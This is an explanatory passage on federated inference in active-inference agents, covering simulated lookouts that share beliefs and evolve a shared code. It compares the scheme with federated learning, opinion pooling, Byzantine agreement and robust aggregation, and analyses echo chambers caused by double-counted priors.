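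In their account, the loop starts with an evolved prior that others are like oneself, which is also a preference for actions that produce evidence of alignment. That would put it in C, along with the goals. They trace it to ancestors who could get enough food only by foraging together and so had to align their intentions. On this view, people communicate because they already have a common interest. Giving two AI agents a shared model of the world but no such preference leaves out what makes people want to understand each other.

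### Repair, disagreement and talk with opponents

People in conversation can repair misunderstandings. In one of the maze-game transcripts, player A counted the boxes along a row and called his position "two along", while player B counted the links between boxes and got one. They seemed to settle the matter, but it came up again about thirty utterances later, and they repeated and rephrased each other's descriptions until they agreed. Pickering and Garrod argue that this kind of repair doesn't require a model of the other person. Each player only has to notice that a description makes no sense under his own scheme, then rephrase it for the other to respond to. A listening songbird also corrects its errors, but it cannot ask the singer to repeat a phrase, and the singer doesn't find out that the listener is lost.

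People can also understand each other and still disagree. Two people who argue about the Conservative and Labour parties must agree on which parties the names refer to and roughly what each stands for, or they would be talking about different things. Pickering and Garrod, using the philosopher David Lewis's terms, describe the speakers as playing a game of cooperation over what the words refer to, though they need not cooperate in the argument itself. The two share a structure and a code, but neither needs to move towards the other's beliefs or preferences.

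A liar depends on the same common code. Pickering and Garrod observe that a maze player who wanted to mislead his partner about his position would still describe it in the partner's scheme. They regard deception as difficult because the speaker has to keep both the true situation and the false one in mind. Choosing not to align also takes some skill. When seven-year-olds in the maze game couldn't understand a partner's description, they failed to switch to a new scheme, whereas older children and adults were twice as likely to do so. Pickering and Garrod later included the decision not to align among the mechanisms of dialogue. Software can easily store a second representation, so lying may not take an artificial agent the effort it takes a person.

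Listeners can also deceive. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs note that a listener signals understanding by letting the conversation go on, and that she can do this even when she hasn't understood. Vasil and colleagues describe a safeguard, which is to pay less attention to partners who don't respond as expected. This would work against the indifferent adult in the infant experiment, but not against a liar who looks back, nods and answers in the partner's own words.

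## Federated inference among agents that broadcast their beliefs

The simulated songbirds could communicate only about their song. In *Federated inference and belief sharing*, Friston and colleagues gave their agents an external world and a way to broadcast their beliefs about it. They call this federated inference. Several agents with a common generative model share their posterior beliefs to infer the state of the world together.

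Three agents sit back to back and keep watch for an intruder. Friston and colleagues compare them to birds on guard against a predator, or to sisters in a garden hiding from their mother. Each agent sees about a third of the horizon and can look to either side to see slightly more. The intruder is friendly or hostile and is at one of nine locations around them, at one of two distances. It stands still or circles the group in either direction.

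The lookouts cannot see movement, so they must infer it from successive positions, and they can tell a friend from an enemy only at the shorter distance. Each lookout tracks the intruder's location, distance and disposition, along with the direction of its own gaze. It receives eight kinds of observation, of which four are visual, one is the direction of its gaze, and three are sounds, one for each variable that concerns the intruder.

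### Adding up the beliefs

Friston and colleagues first write down what would happen if the agents could pass their beliefs straight to each other. Agent n's belief about a shared variable, such as the intruder's location, would be:

$$s^{n}=\sigma\Big(\mu_{A}^{n}+\mu_{\rightarrow}^{n}+\mu_{\leftarrow}^{n}+\sum_{m}\big(\mu_{A}^{m}+\mu_{\rightarrow}^{m}+\mu_{\leftarrow}^{m}\big)\Big)$$

Each μ is a set of log-probabilities. $\mu_A$ holds the evidence from the agent's latest observation, $\mu_\rightarrow$ what its earlier beliefs predict for the present, and $\mu_\leftarrow$ what its later beliefs imply about the present. σ exponentiates the total and rescales it into probabilities. Without the sum over m, this is ordinary inference by a single agent. The sum adds the complete log posterior of every agent that n listens to. Friston and colleagues show that agents following this rule come to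 share the beliefs that minimise the free energy of the whole group.

The rule differs from ordinary Bayesian updating because each bracket contains the other agent's prior as well as its evidence. Suppose two warehouse robots have the same sensor but different prior probabilities that a corridor is blocked, 0.2 for robot A and 0.5 for robot B. A hears a beep and B hears nothing. The table gives log-odds, with probabilities in brackets.

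| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | −1.39 (0.20) | 0 (0.50) |
| Own evidence | +2.08 | −1.50 |
| Belief before any message | 0.69 (0.67) | −1.50 (0.18) |
| Belief if they exchange evidence only | −0.81 (0.31) | 0.58 (0.64) |
| Belief if they exchange posteriors | −0.81 (0.31) | −0.81 (0.31) |

If the robots exchange only their evidence, they still disagree afterwards because they started with different priors. If they exchange posteriors, they reach the same belief. A's belief is the same in both cases, since B had no prior opinion to pass on. B's belief is 0.64 when they exchange only evidence and 0.31 when they exchange posteriors, and the whole difference comes from A's prior.

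This helps B if A has been driving past the corridor all week and its 0.2 reflects what it found. If the 0.2 is a factory default, B has mistaken a setting for knowledge and can't detect the error from the message. If both robots had started at 0.2, the sum would have counted that prior twice. *Belief sharing* (Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2024) gives this double counting as its main objection to the scheme.

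### From a hive mind back to separate agents

Friston and colleagues liken the consensus to a "hive mind" but see a difficulty with it. Agents that feed their log posteriors directly into each other's inference have no Markov blanket between them, so by the theory's definition they are parts of one agent.

Their solution is to send the beliefs through the world. Each variable that the lookouts share gets its own channel of sound. A lookout turns its belief into a sound by means of a likelihood array A, and the others use the same array to work out what belief the sound expresses. In symbols, if o is the sound that agent n hears, with one probability for each possible call, then

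$$\ln o=\sum_{m}\ln\,(A\,s^{m}),\qquad \mu_A^{n}=\ln\,(o\cdot A)$$

up to constants that disappear when the agent rescales its belief. Friston and colleagues set A to the identity matrix, in which each location has its own call. The message from the agent's ears is then exactly the sum of the others' log posteriors, as in the rule for direct exchange. The array could also be any permutation of the identity matrix. The call for location 3 might as well mean location 8, provided that every lookout uses it that way.

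The usual message in active inference averages the logarithms of the entries of A. When A is an identity matrix, most of its entries are zero and have logarithms of minus infinity, so any uncertainty in the sound would make the calculation fail. Friston and colleagues instead take the logarithm of the average, which is an upper bound on the usual message.

Communicating through sound gives the lookouts the same beliefs as direct exchange, which are the beliefs a hive mind would have. But with sound, each lookout has its own array linking what it hears to its beliefs. That array can be vague, mistaken or still unlearned, or the lookout can give it less weight, none of which is possible with direct exchange. In all the language experiments that follow, Friston and colleagues change this array and observe the effects.

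Separate agents may still count as one larger agent if there is a blanket around the whole group, and according to *As One and Many* (2024) this larger agent can have its own generative model. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) finds that blanket by separating the states that face the outside world from those that couple the members to each other. The lookouts' eyes and gaze connect the group to the outside world, while their calls connect them to each other. If an intruder could hear the calls, they would also be part of the group's boundary with the world.

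In the white paper *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, Friston and colleagues are wary of the insect colony as a model for shared intelligence because most of its members are replaceable copies of each other. They want a network of agents with different experiences and knowledge. The update rule only partly allows this, because the lookouts keep their different views of the horizon but end up with the same belief about where the intruder is. If one lookout has a better prior than the others, the rule dilutes it with theirs.

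### Loud and quiet voices

A call carries more information than a word because it gives a probability for every location, conveying both what the lookout believes and how sure it is. Friston and colleagues describe an uncertain agent as speaking quietly, and a confident one as speaking loudly and clearly enough to dominate.

This loudness arises because adding logarithms multiplies probabilities. A lookout with no idea assigns 1/9 to every location, which multiplies everything by the same number and has no effect. Suppose two lookouts each give location 2 a probability of 0.5, the third gives location 5 a probability of 0.9, and each spreads the rest evenly over the other locations. After normalising, the product gives location 5 a probability of 0.50 and location 2 a probability of 0.45, so the one lookout that is 90% sure outweighs the two that are half sure.

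This is sensible if the lookouts are as reliable as they are confident. In the simulation they are, or nearly so, because they all have correct models of the scene.

The lookouts do not hear their own calls. Friston and colleagues explain that an agent that did would count its own belief twice, and they connect this with sensory attenuation, which also kept the songbirds from being misled by their own voices. Unlike the songbirds, the lookouts don't take turns. They all call at every step, just as the world produces its next observation. A call therefore can't include what the lookout is seeing at that moment, and is in effect a forecast from the step before. If a lookout thinks the intruder is at location 3 and moving clockwise, it should call location 4. How useful the call is depends on whether the lookout has worked out the direction of movement, which it can't see.

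### What the calls were worth

Friston and colleagues ran the same episode with and without communication. The intruder started at the first location and moved clockwise for eight steps, about two seconds of simulated time. To prevent communication, they reduced the precision of the sound arrays to zero, so the lookouts could neither make nor understand calls.

The first lookout saw the intruder at the start, the second at step three, and the third at step five, when the intruder appeared at the edge of its vision. When the lookouts could not communicate, the third formed a precise belief about the intruder's location only at step five. When it could hear the others, it had settled on the location by step three, before it could see anything there.

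Communication also lowered the lookouts' free energy, except at step three, when the first lookout did slightly worse than it had in silence. Friston and colleagues suggest that it was "a little distracted" by the other two. It had the best view of the intruder and so had the least to learn from the others, but the simulation required it to keep broadcasting.

The comparison demonstrates the mechanism, but it covers a single path, and the intruder moved in a way that the lookouts' models allowed for. It therefore doesn't show how often calls would help, or what effect they would have if all three lookouts misjudged the intruder's movements in the same way.

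### A child learns the calls

In the next experiments, Friston and colleagues no longer assumed that every agent knows the code. They added a new agent, the child of the first lookout, that saw and heard exactly what its parent did but had a completely uninformative array for sounds.

The child learns by counting. For each kind of sound it keeps a table with a row for every call and a column for every state, such as a location. At each step it adds one unit to the table, spread over the cells according to what it heard and where it believes the intruder to be. Dividing each column by its total gives the child's current A. The full update, with a as the table and Δa as the new unit, is

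$$a\;\leftarrow\;\frac{\eta}{\eta+p}\,\big(a+p\,\Delta a\big)$$

where p is the probability of accepting the new unit. It is higher when the unit would strengthen the statistical link between calls and states, so the child prefers experiences that make the code clearer. The fraction in front makes it forget. The total count settles at η, which Friston and colleagues set to 32. Once it has settled, an observation keeps about 37% of its original weight after 32 more accepted updates. A smaller η would make a more impressionable agent. They justify forgetting on the grounds that the child's world contains other agents that are also learning, so old evidence goes out of date.

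The child started with a count of one in every cell. After 32 episodes of 16 steps each, about two minutes of simulated time, its array nearly matched its parent's. In some episodes it learned nothing about the calls for friend and enemy, because the intruder never came close enough for anyone to tell which it was.

The child then replaced its parent, the next lookout had a child, and so on until none of the original agents were left. By the fourth generation the code was almost identical to the original, though slightly less precise for distance and disposition. The newcomers started without any of the code but with the rest of the model, including the nine locations and correct vision, so they only had to learn which call went with which thing they could already see.

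### A code from nothing

Friston and colleagues then removed the code from all three agents, replacing their sound arrays with small random numbers, and let them watch intruders together for 512 episodes. By episode 128, a few clear calls had appeared and the three agents' arrays had become nearly identical. By the end, almost every location had its own call, though locations 5 and 6 shared one, and all three agents used the calls in the same way. Their code differed from that of the earlier lookouts, so the two groups could not have understood each other.

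Using the same call for two locations loses little information. Friston and colleagues measure the quality of the code by its mutual information, which is how much hearing a call reduces uncertainty about the location. With nine equally likely locations, separate calls would give ln 9, or 2.20 natural units, and sharing one call between two locations lowers this to 2.04. The simulated value levelled off at about two.

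The agents' random arrays turn into a common language because each agent uses the same array to speak and to listen. If agent 1 happens to favour some call when the intruder is at location 4, the other two hear that call while believing the intruder is there, and their counts for the pairing go up. They are then more likely to make the same call when the intruder is there, which makes agent 1 more likely to hear the call it expects.

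Counting alone does not produce a clean code, so a second process, Bayesian model reduction, prunes the tables. After some learning, the agent considers a simpler prior, with counts concentrated in fewer cells, and uses its existing counts to calculate whether the data would have been more probable under that prior. It then shifts towards the simpler prior to the extent that the data support it. Friston and colleagues write that this form of selection is "guaranteed to select structures with precise or unambiguous probabilistic mappings", so the simulations were almost bound to produce precise calls. It is more informative that the three agents arrived at the same calls, and this agreement depended on their hearing each other while they watched the same intruder.

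Three agents that all hear one another are a special case. In *Social Reality Construction via Active Inference* (2026), agents on a social network communicated only with their neighbours, and the cohesive groups that formed matched the clusters in the network. A large population of lookouts connected in a similar way might well develop several dialects.

### Learning to see by listening

In the last experiment, all three agents knew the calls, but the third had an untrained visual array, so it could not initially interpret what it saw. It could hear the other two describe the intruder. By about 64 episodes, it had learned to see well enough that its beliefs were indistinguishable from those of the experienced lookouts. When Friston and colleagues also made the novice deaf, it learned slowly and was still not competent after 512 episodes.

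The result is probably the most useful of the set for anyone building agents, because a machine with a new sensor could calibrate it against the reports of machines that already understand the scene. Bad reports, however, would do lasting damage. Most false messages give an agent a false belief that later observations can correct, but a novice uses the reports to learn what its observations mean. If its teachers consistently reported location 4 when the intruder was at location 7, the novice would learn to interpret the sight of an intruder at 7 as a sign that it was at 4, and its own observations would then seem to confirm the error.

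### What the lookouts have in common

The lookouts agree on which variables exist and what values they can take. They also describe locations in a shared frame of reference, so location 5 is the same place for all of them. If each used its own frame, "straight ahead" would mean three different places, since they sit back to back. Friston and colleagues believe that agents with their own frames could manage with a separate array for each agent, but they did not simulate it. The communication channel must also work. Friston and colleagues give the example of animals adapted to talk on land, for which a common language isn't enough under water.

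In *From joint attention to shared symbols*, Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (2026) point out that federated inference begins with a common world model. They instead assume only that two agents attend to the same object, which each perceives in its own way and sorts into private categories. The speaker proposes a word that suits its own perception. The listener accepts or rejects it by comparing how probable its own perception is under the proposed word and under the current one. If the perception is a quarter as probable under the proposed word, the listener accepts that word a quarter of the time. In a test with 256 objects from four categories, agents that did this recovered the true categories better than the comparison agents.

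This is still a small experiment, and the theory behind it assumes that the world comes in categories. But Taniguchi and colleagues' listener checks each word against what it perceives, whereas a lookout adds every caller's belief to its own, whether or not the two are compatible.

That would matter if a lookout lied. In the simulations none of them can, because a call is the agent's belief passed through A, and the agents cannot call anything else. Suppose that two honest lookouts each give location 2 a probability of 0.9, and a third claims to be 99.9% sure of location 7, again with the rest spread evenly. Multiplying the probabilities gives location 7 a probability of 0.61. The liar outweighs two confident lookouts just by claiming more certainty, without any penalty. A claim of complete certainty would override any number of lookouts who were less than certain.

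The white paper's method for choosing whom to listen to does not help against liars either. Friston and colleagues call the choice of messages "in principle" a solved problem, because an agent can attend to whichever message it expects to be most informative. That rule would seem to favor a liar with startling news.

The lookouts also have no conflicting interests, since their only preference is to gain information and what one learns takes nothing away from the others. The variable for the intruder's disposition, "friend or foe", assumes this common interest too. All three lookouts can share it only if the intruder is a friend to all of them or to none. If the intruder were one lookout's ally and another's enemy, the two would need different variables, and the lookout allied with the intruder might prefer not to broadcast its beliefs.

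### Individual and group optima

Friston and colleagues note that each agent can reach a point where no small change in its own beliefs would lower its free energy, even though the group as a whole could still do better. They have in mind animals that read each other's movements rather than hear explicit calls, a setting in which noise can spread through the group. They write that it is an open question how agents should update their models to lower the group's free energy instead of their own.

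The problem can also arise when the messages are perfect. Every lookout tries to look where the group thinks the intruder is, because it expects to learn most there. This does no harm if there is only one intruder, but a second could approach unseen. Wu, Imani and colleagues (2026) observe in *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference* that federated inference is meant to produce agreement about the present state and does nothing to divide exploration among the agents.

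Suppose two robots share the belief that corridor 1 has a 0.5 chance of being blocked and corridor 2 a 0.2 chance, and that either robot can find out whether a corridor is blocked by going to look. Checking corridor 1 yields an expected 0.69 nats of information, and checking corridor 2 yields 0.50. Both robots therefore choose corridor 1. Each counts the full 0.69 as the value of its own plan, but together they learn only 0.69, whereas they would learn 1.19 if they split up. Wu and colleagues prove that the robots cannot recover this loss by combining their findings better afterward, because it is fixed once they have chosen their plans.

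To avoid duplicating effort, the robots choose their plans in order. In many cases the first can announce the evidence it expects to collect, and the next plans as if that evidence had already arrived. This can fail when the question has a fixed list of answers, such as whether a corridor is blocked or clear, because the possible readings may cancel out on average and leave the next robot's belief unchanged. The next robot then has to consider each of the first one's possible findings separately. In the corridor example, either finding would settle corridor 1, so the second robot has nothing to gain there and goes to corridor 2. When the later robots can calculate exactly how much information their plans would add, the team is certain to get at least half the information that the best joint plan would yield. In simulations of three kinds of exploration task, choosing in order removed the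 duplicated effort, while a better rule for merging beliefs left it unchanged. The robots have to broadcast their plans as well as their beliefs, and the scheme depends on them carrying out those plans.

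## Federated inference compared with federated learning and consensus algorithms

Federated inference is named partly after federated learning, in which many devices train one model without pooling their data. It also addresses the older problem of how a group can reach one opinion, which statisticians and computer scientists have studied for decades. Some of their methods offer guarantees that the lookouts' rule of adding log posteriors does not.

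### Averaging models during training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated averaging. They worked at Google and wanted to train neural networks on photos and messages that should not leave people's phones. A server holds the network's current parameters, w. In each round it sends them to a random selection of phones, each of which trains the network on its own data and returns the changed parameters. The server then averages what it receives:

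$$w_{t+1}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,w^k_{t+1}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of examples on phone k and n is the total, so phones with more data count for more.

Averaging works only if the phones start each round from the same parameters. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters, the result was much worse than either network. Averaging two that had started from the same parameters produced a network better than either. The lookouts' condition is easier to meet, since even a novice with an untrained visual array can use the others' calls.

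Federated averaging saves a lot of communication. In predicting the next word in social media posts, with over 500,000 authors as clients, it reached 10.5% accuracy in 35 rounds, while a baseline that averaged after every training step took 820. How much it saves depends on how the data is divided. When clients held a random mix of handwritten digits, it reached 99% accuracy in as few as 18 rounds, while the baseline took 626. When most clients had only two of the ten digits, its best setting took 173 rounds and the baseline took 483, but another setting took 1,000. Uneven data helped, however, in predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays. When each client held the lines of one role, federated averaging took 41 rounds and the baseline took 3,906. When the text was divided evenly at random, they took 192 and 2,488. McMahan and colleagues suspect that uneven data helped because some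 roles have a lot of lines, which makes extra training on the client worthwhile.

Federated inference pools beliefs during use, unlike federated averaging, which pools parameters during training. Through averaging, two warehouse robots could learn how often a sensor beeps in front of a blocked corridor, but neither would learn that the other has just heard a beep.

Researchers have since changed both the messages and the network. *Decentralized Federated Learning* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2021) removes the server by having devices average their models with their neighbours, and proves that training still converges. *Beyond Weights and Gradients* (Vargas Guerrero, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 202 recent papers and finds clients sending small adapters for large pre-trained models, summary statistics and synthetic data. Some clients send "soft labels", the probabilities that their models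 give to each possible answer on a common set of examples. Soft labels are the closest of these messages to shared beliefs, although their purpose is still to train a model. Federated learning has also reached large institutions. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) cites a June 2026 talk on training language models across the laboratories of the US National Nuclear Security Administration. *Understanding Developer Pain Points in Federated Learning* (2026) lists unstable training on uneven data among the difficulties that developers still face.

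### Pooling beliefs about parameters

Partitioned variational inference lies between the two approaches, because its clients exchange beliefs, but beliefs about a model's parameters. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *Partitioned Variational Inference*, proposed it, and Ashman, Bui and colleagues (2022), in a paper of the same name, developed the theory. The group's belief about the parameters θ is a product:

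$$q(\theta)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\prod_m t_m(\theta)$$

p is the prior, and $t_m$ is client m's contribution, which approximates the likelihood of its data. The server sends q to a client. The client takes out its old contribution, puts the actual likelihood of its data in its place, and finds the closest manageable distribution by minimising a variational free energy. It then sends back only the change in its contribution, and the server multiplies q by that change.

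Suppose two robots want to estimate the probability θ that a new sensor beeps in front of a blocked corridor, and they start with a uniform prior over θ. Robot A heard 8 beeps in 10 trials and robot B heard 3 in 5, so A contributes θ⁸(1−θ)² and B contributes θ³(1−θ)². The server combines these into a belief with a mean of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.11. Averaging the two observed rates, weighted by number of trials, would give 0.73 without a measure of uncertainty. If the server asks A again before A has new data, A reports no change, so the server doesn't count the prior or A's data twice.

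Ashman and colleagues prove that if the process converges, it reaches a solution that variational inference could have found with all the data on one machine. The process might oscillate or diverge, but smaller update steps prevented this in their experiments.

Unlike these messages, the lookouts' calls include the sender's prior. They also describe an intruder that may move at every step, whereas θ stays the same for many rounds. Partitioned variational inference would work well for the tables of counts in which the lookouts store their code, because multiplying contributions to such tables amounts to adding counts.

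### Two ways to pool opinions

In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple way for a group to reach consensus. Each member replaces its probability with a weighted average of everyone's, and the group repeats this until the numbers stop changing. The probabilities converge to a single value if every member keeps some weight on its own opinion and can influence every other member, directly or through others. That value lies within the range of the original opinions.

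Logarithmic pooling multiplies the probabilities instead, after raising each to the power of its weight:

$$p(x)\;\propto\;\prod_i p_i(x)^{w_i}$$

For a question with two answers, such as whether a corridor is blocked, the result again lies within the original range if the weights add to one. The lookouts' rule is logarithmic pooling with a weight of one for every member, so its result can fall outside that range. If three robots each give a probability of 0.8 that a corridor is blocked, DeGroot's rule leaves them at 0.8 and the lookouts' rule raises them to 0.98.

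Now suppose that robots A and B say 0.8 and robot C says 0.01. Their log-odds are 1.39, 1.39 and −4.60.

| Rule | Calculation | Probability that the corridor is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Linear average, equal weights | (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.01) / 3 | 0.54 |
| Logarithmic pool, weights of one third | log-odds of −1.82 / 3 = −0.61 | 0.35 |
| Logarithmic pool, weights of one (the lookouts' rule) | log-odds of −1.82 | 0.14 |

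Under the linear average the corridor is probably blocked, and under the other two it is probably clear. The best answer depends on where the opinions came from. If all three robots started from even odds and made independent observations with correct sensor models, Bayes' theorem gives exactly 0.14. If C's sensor is broken, the linear average limits the error it causes.

Averaging also limits the damage from a lie. By claiming a probability of zero, C can lower the average only to 0.53, whereas under logarithmic pooling a single zero makes the group's probability zero. But this protection disappears if the robots average repeatedly. Suppose each robot gives half the weight to its own opinion and a quarter to each of the others, and C never moves from 0.01. After ten rounds A and B have fallen to 0.05, and they eventually converge to C's 0.01.

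### Agreement when some members lie

Computer scientists treat lying members as part of the problem of agreement. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a group of generals, some of whom may be traitors, who surround an enemy city and can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that must be the order he sent.

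With three generals and one traitor, this is impossible. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that he was told to retreat. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, Lieutenant 1 must attack. If the commander gave them different orders, Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages, so he must attack in that case too. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey an order to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

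A fourth general solves the problem, because the three lieutenants can tell each other what the commander told them and each follow the majority. A group needs at least 3m + 1 members to withstand m traitors, so fewer than a third may be traitors. Approximate agreement, for example on a time of attack to within ten minutes, is just as hard, so the limit also matters to agents that exchange probabilities. The limit disappears if the generals can sign their messages with unforgeable signatures.

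Protection against traitors can take many messages. In Lamport and colleagues' algorithm for unsigned messages, four members need 9 messages to agree on what one of them said if there is one traitor, and seven members need 156 if there are two. Later algorithms need far fewer.

Agreeing on what everyone said does not make it true, so members also need a robust way to combine the values, such as a majority vote or a median. The simulated lookouts agree on what was said because everyone hears the same sounds, so no lookout can tell its two partners different things. Agents would lose this protection in a network where they address messages to each other, as the proponents envisage in their white paper. The lookouts have no robust way to combine values, because a listener hears only the sum of the others' calls and can't tell who said what or take a median.

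### Robust averaging and the lone witness

Federated averaging has a similar weakness, and McMahan and colleagues left corrupted updates out of scope. If four clients propose values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for a parameter and a fifth sends 100, the average is 20.8. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a statistic that a few extreme values cannot move far, such as the median (1.0 here) or a mean that leaves out the highest and lowest values. If a trusted server sends everyone the same result and more than half the clients are honest, the median stays within the range of the honest values.

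These methods work poorly when honest clients have very different data. A phone that holds only sevens and nines will send unusual updates, and taking the median may discard them as if they were sabotage. These methods also conflict with secure aggregation, a common privacy measure that uses cryptography to show the server only the sum of the updates, so the server cannot compute their median.

Taking the median would work even worse for the lookouts, because often only one of them can see the intruder. Suppose that lookout gives the intruder's true location a probability of 0.9, and the other two, who have no information, each give it 1/9. The median is 1/9, so the group loses the only useful report. Robust pooling needs several members who can observe the same thing, whereas belief sharing is most valuable when each member sees something the others can't. A designer could give the lookouts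 overlapping views, but would then need more lookouts to cover the same horizon.

| Method | Message and timing | What the receiver computes | Guarantee | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | Parameters, once per training round | Average weighted by amount of data | Convergence proofs for some versions | Very uneven data, too much local training, corrupted updates |
| Partitioned variational inference | Change in a client's contribution, over many rounds | Product with the current belief | If it settles, a solution of variational inference on all the data | Oscillation, false contributions |
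| DeGroot averaging | A probability, repeated until it settles | Weighted average | Consensus within the original range | A member that never updates |
| Byzantine agreement | A value, which the others relay | Majority or median | Honest members agree, and accept an honest sender's value | A third or more faulty, if messages are unsigned |
| Robust aggregation | Parameters or updates, once per round | Median or trimmed mean | A few bad updates have limited effect | Honest clients that differ too much, or too many dishonest ones |
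| Federated inference | Posterior beliefs, at every time step | Sum of log posteriors | Beliefs that minimise joint free energy | Overconfident or lying members, mismatched models |

The guarantee in the last row is a consensus result that Friston and colleagues derive for agents that share a model and report their beliefs truthfully. It sets no limit on the number of faulty members because the derivation assumes there are none. Sending evidence without the prior, as *Belief sharing* recommends, keeps agents from counting the prior repeatedly, but a dishonest agent can still invent evidence.

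### Traffic, privacy and uncertainty

Friston and colleagues claim that federated inference has several advantages over conventional federated learning. One is more efficient communication, because agents share information only when expected free energy shows that it is needed. The simulation does not test this, because the lookouts call at every step.

The messages are small. A lookout's beliefs about location, distance and disposition take 13 numbers, while the network in McMahan and colleagues' next-word task has almost five million parameters. But the beliefs describe one intruder and the network is a language model, so it would be fairer to compare the beliefs with the raw observations behind them. What a lookout sees at one step, together with the direction of its gaze, falls into a few hundred possible combinations, which nine bits can encode. Thirteen numbers at ordinary precision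 take 416 bits. In this simulation, sharing beliefs would therefore take more traffic than sharing data, although receivers of the data would need to know how the world looks from each sender's position. For robots with cameras, sharing beliefs would take less traffic. In *Semantic Communication meets System 2 ML*, a vision paper on 6G wireless networks, Bennis and Lahlou (2025) ask whether machines could transmit less data by relying on reasoning and knowledge.

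Friston and colleagues also suggest that agents gain privacy by developing their own code, which outsiders could not decipher. But the child in their experiment learned the code just by watching and listening, and an eavesdropper with the same view could learn it the same way.

A shared model can even make it easier to infer an agent's observations from its messages. Suppose a robot starts with log-odds of −1.39 that the corridor is blocked and then announces 0.69. Anyone with the same model can subtract the first number from the second, get 2.08, and conclude that the sensor beeped. Federated learning has the same problem. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that updates to a simple word-count model can reveal the exact words someone typed, and Vargas Guerrero and colleagues describe later attacks that recover private data from gradients. They stress that privacy loss adds up over rounds,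 which matters for agents that broadcast several times a second.

Contrary to another suggestion, agents would not achieve differential privacy just by sending total counts instead of individual observations. Differential privacy is a formal guarantee that a published result would be almost equally probable without any one person's data. Exact totals can reveal that data. If a count is 41 before a new member contributes and 42 afterwards, the member's contribution was 1. Algorithms normally add random noise to get the guarantee. *Differentially private partitioned variational inference* (Heikkilä, 2022) adds it either while each client computes its contribution or when the updates reach the shared model.

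The claim that shared beliefs include their uncertainty is the best founded of the three, since it follows from the form of the message. Partitioned variational inference has the same advantage, and Ashman and colleagues tested it on logistic regression and Bayesian neural networks with unevenly divided data. Friston and colleagues compared lookouts that shared full distributions with lookouts that shared nothing. They did not test lookouts that shared only their best guess, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from sharing probabilities.

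### Networks and robot teams

Engineers have begun to use active inference in systems that have to cope with failures. Bennis, Samarakoon and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems*, propose wireless networks built from agents that sense, predict and plan. Minimising free energy is one way these agents could learn a model of their surroundings. The researchers expect such networks to face disturbances that include misinformation and compromised nodes. They emphasise recovering quickly and reorganising afterwards, because a network designed in advance for the worst case would need far too much spare capacity.

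Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Probabilistic Inference and Behavior Trees*, applied active inference to teams of robots and tested it in simulation and on real machines, on tasks that included navigating a maze and handling objects together. The robots send each other their intended plans instead of their posterior beliefs. Each robot adds its partners' plans to its own options and then chooses by expected free energy. Wang and colleagues report over 70% fewer nodes in the behaviour trees, the branching programs that control the robots. This makes the programs simpler, but the node count doesn't measure traffic between the robots.

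A robot in this scheme carries out its chosen plan only if it is connected to every other member of the team, and otherwise it waits. One robot can therefore stop the whole team if its radio breaks or it disconnects on purpose. Lamport and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by having generals treat a missing message as an order to retreat, so a traitor can't prevent a decision by staying silent.

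## Double-counted evidence and echo chambers

When the lookouts add their whole log posteriors, they count their shared prior more than once. The error grows with every exchange because the agents send each other the inflated result in the next round.

Suppose two warehouse robots each think there is a 60% chance that a corridor is blocked. Their sensors have failed, so they learn nothing more about the corridor, but they still exchange beliefs once a round. The table compares exchanging beliefs with likelihood sharing, in which a robot sends only the evidence from its latest observation.

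| Round | Log-odds when sharing posteriors | Belief when sharing posteriors | Belief when sharing likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.41 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 0.81 | 69% | 60% |
| 2 | 1.62 | 84% | 60% |
| 3 | 3.24 | 96% | 60% |

Each exchange of posteriors doubles the log-odds. In a group of n robots, each exchange would multiply them by n, so three robots would reach 97% in two rounds. The result doesn't depend on the actual state of the corridor. If the two robots had started at 40%, they would have ended up 96% sure that it was clear. Under likelihood sharing, a robot that has observed nothing has nothing to send, so its partner adds zero to its log-odds.

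The same distortion affects real evidence. Suppose one robot's sensor beeped once before it failed, and that a beep adds 2.08 to the log-odds. Both robots give that beep a weight of 2.08 after the first exchange, 4.16 after the second and 16.6 after the fourth, which is eight times the weight of a new beep. An early false reading could therefore outweigh several correct ones later.

The effect is weaker if the robots expect the world to change, because each belief fades a little before the robot sends it. With a 10% chance in each round that the corridor changes from blocked to clear or back, the two robots' beliefs would rise to 98% and stay there. The echo would die out only if that chance were above 25%.

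### A search for a hidden object

Çatal and colleagues produced this fault in a simulated search, in which agents move around a network of numbered locations looking for a stationary object. Each agent knows its own position almost exactly, has a sensor that is right 80% of the time about whether the object is there, and receives the other agents' beliefs about where the object is. Its only preference is to see the object.

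In the first simulation, two agents started with a slight belief that the object was at location 11 or 13. Çatal and colleagues restricted the agents' movement so that they could not gather more evidence, yet both became more and more confident. The researchers call this an echo chamber. Agents seldom get out of one unless they all change their beliefs enough at the same time.

The second simulation had four agents that could move freely. They all started with a strong belief that the object was at location 1, as might happen after collecting faulty evidence over a long run. Every agent eventually went to location 1 and found nothing, but none could rule it out because the other three agents' beliefs overrode what it saw. Çatal and colleagues call this self-doubt.

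A small calculation shows how a belief can survive direct evidence against it. Suppose two agents are both at a location, are 95% sure that the object is there, and see nothing. With their sensor, this divides each agent's odds by four. When they then exchange posteriors, their odds multiply:

| Round | Belief when sharing posteriors | Belief when sharing likelihoods |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 95% | 95% |
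| 1 | 96% | 54% |
| 2 | 97% | 7% |
| 3 | 98% | 0.5% |

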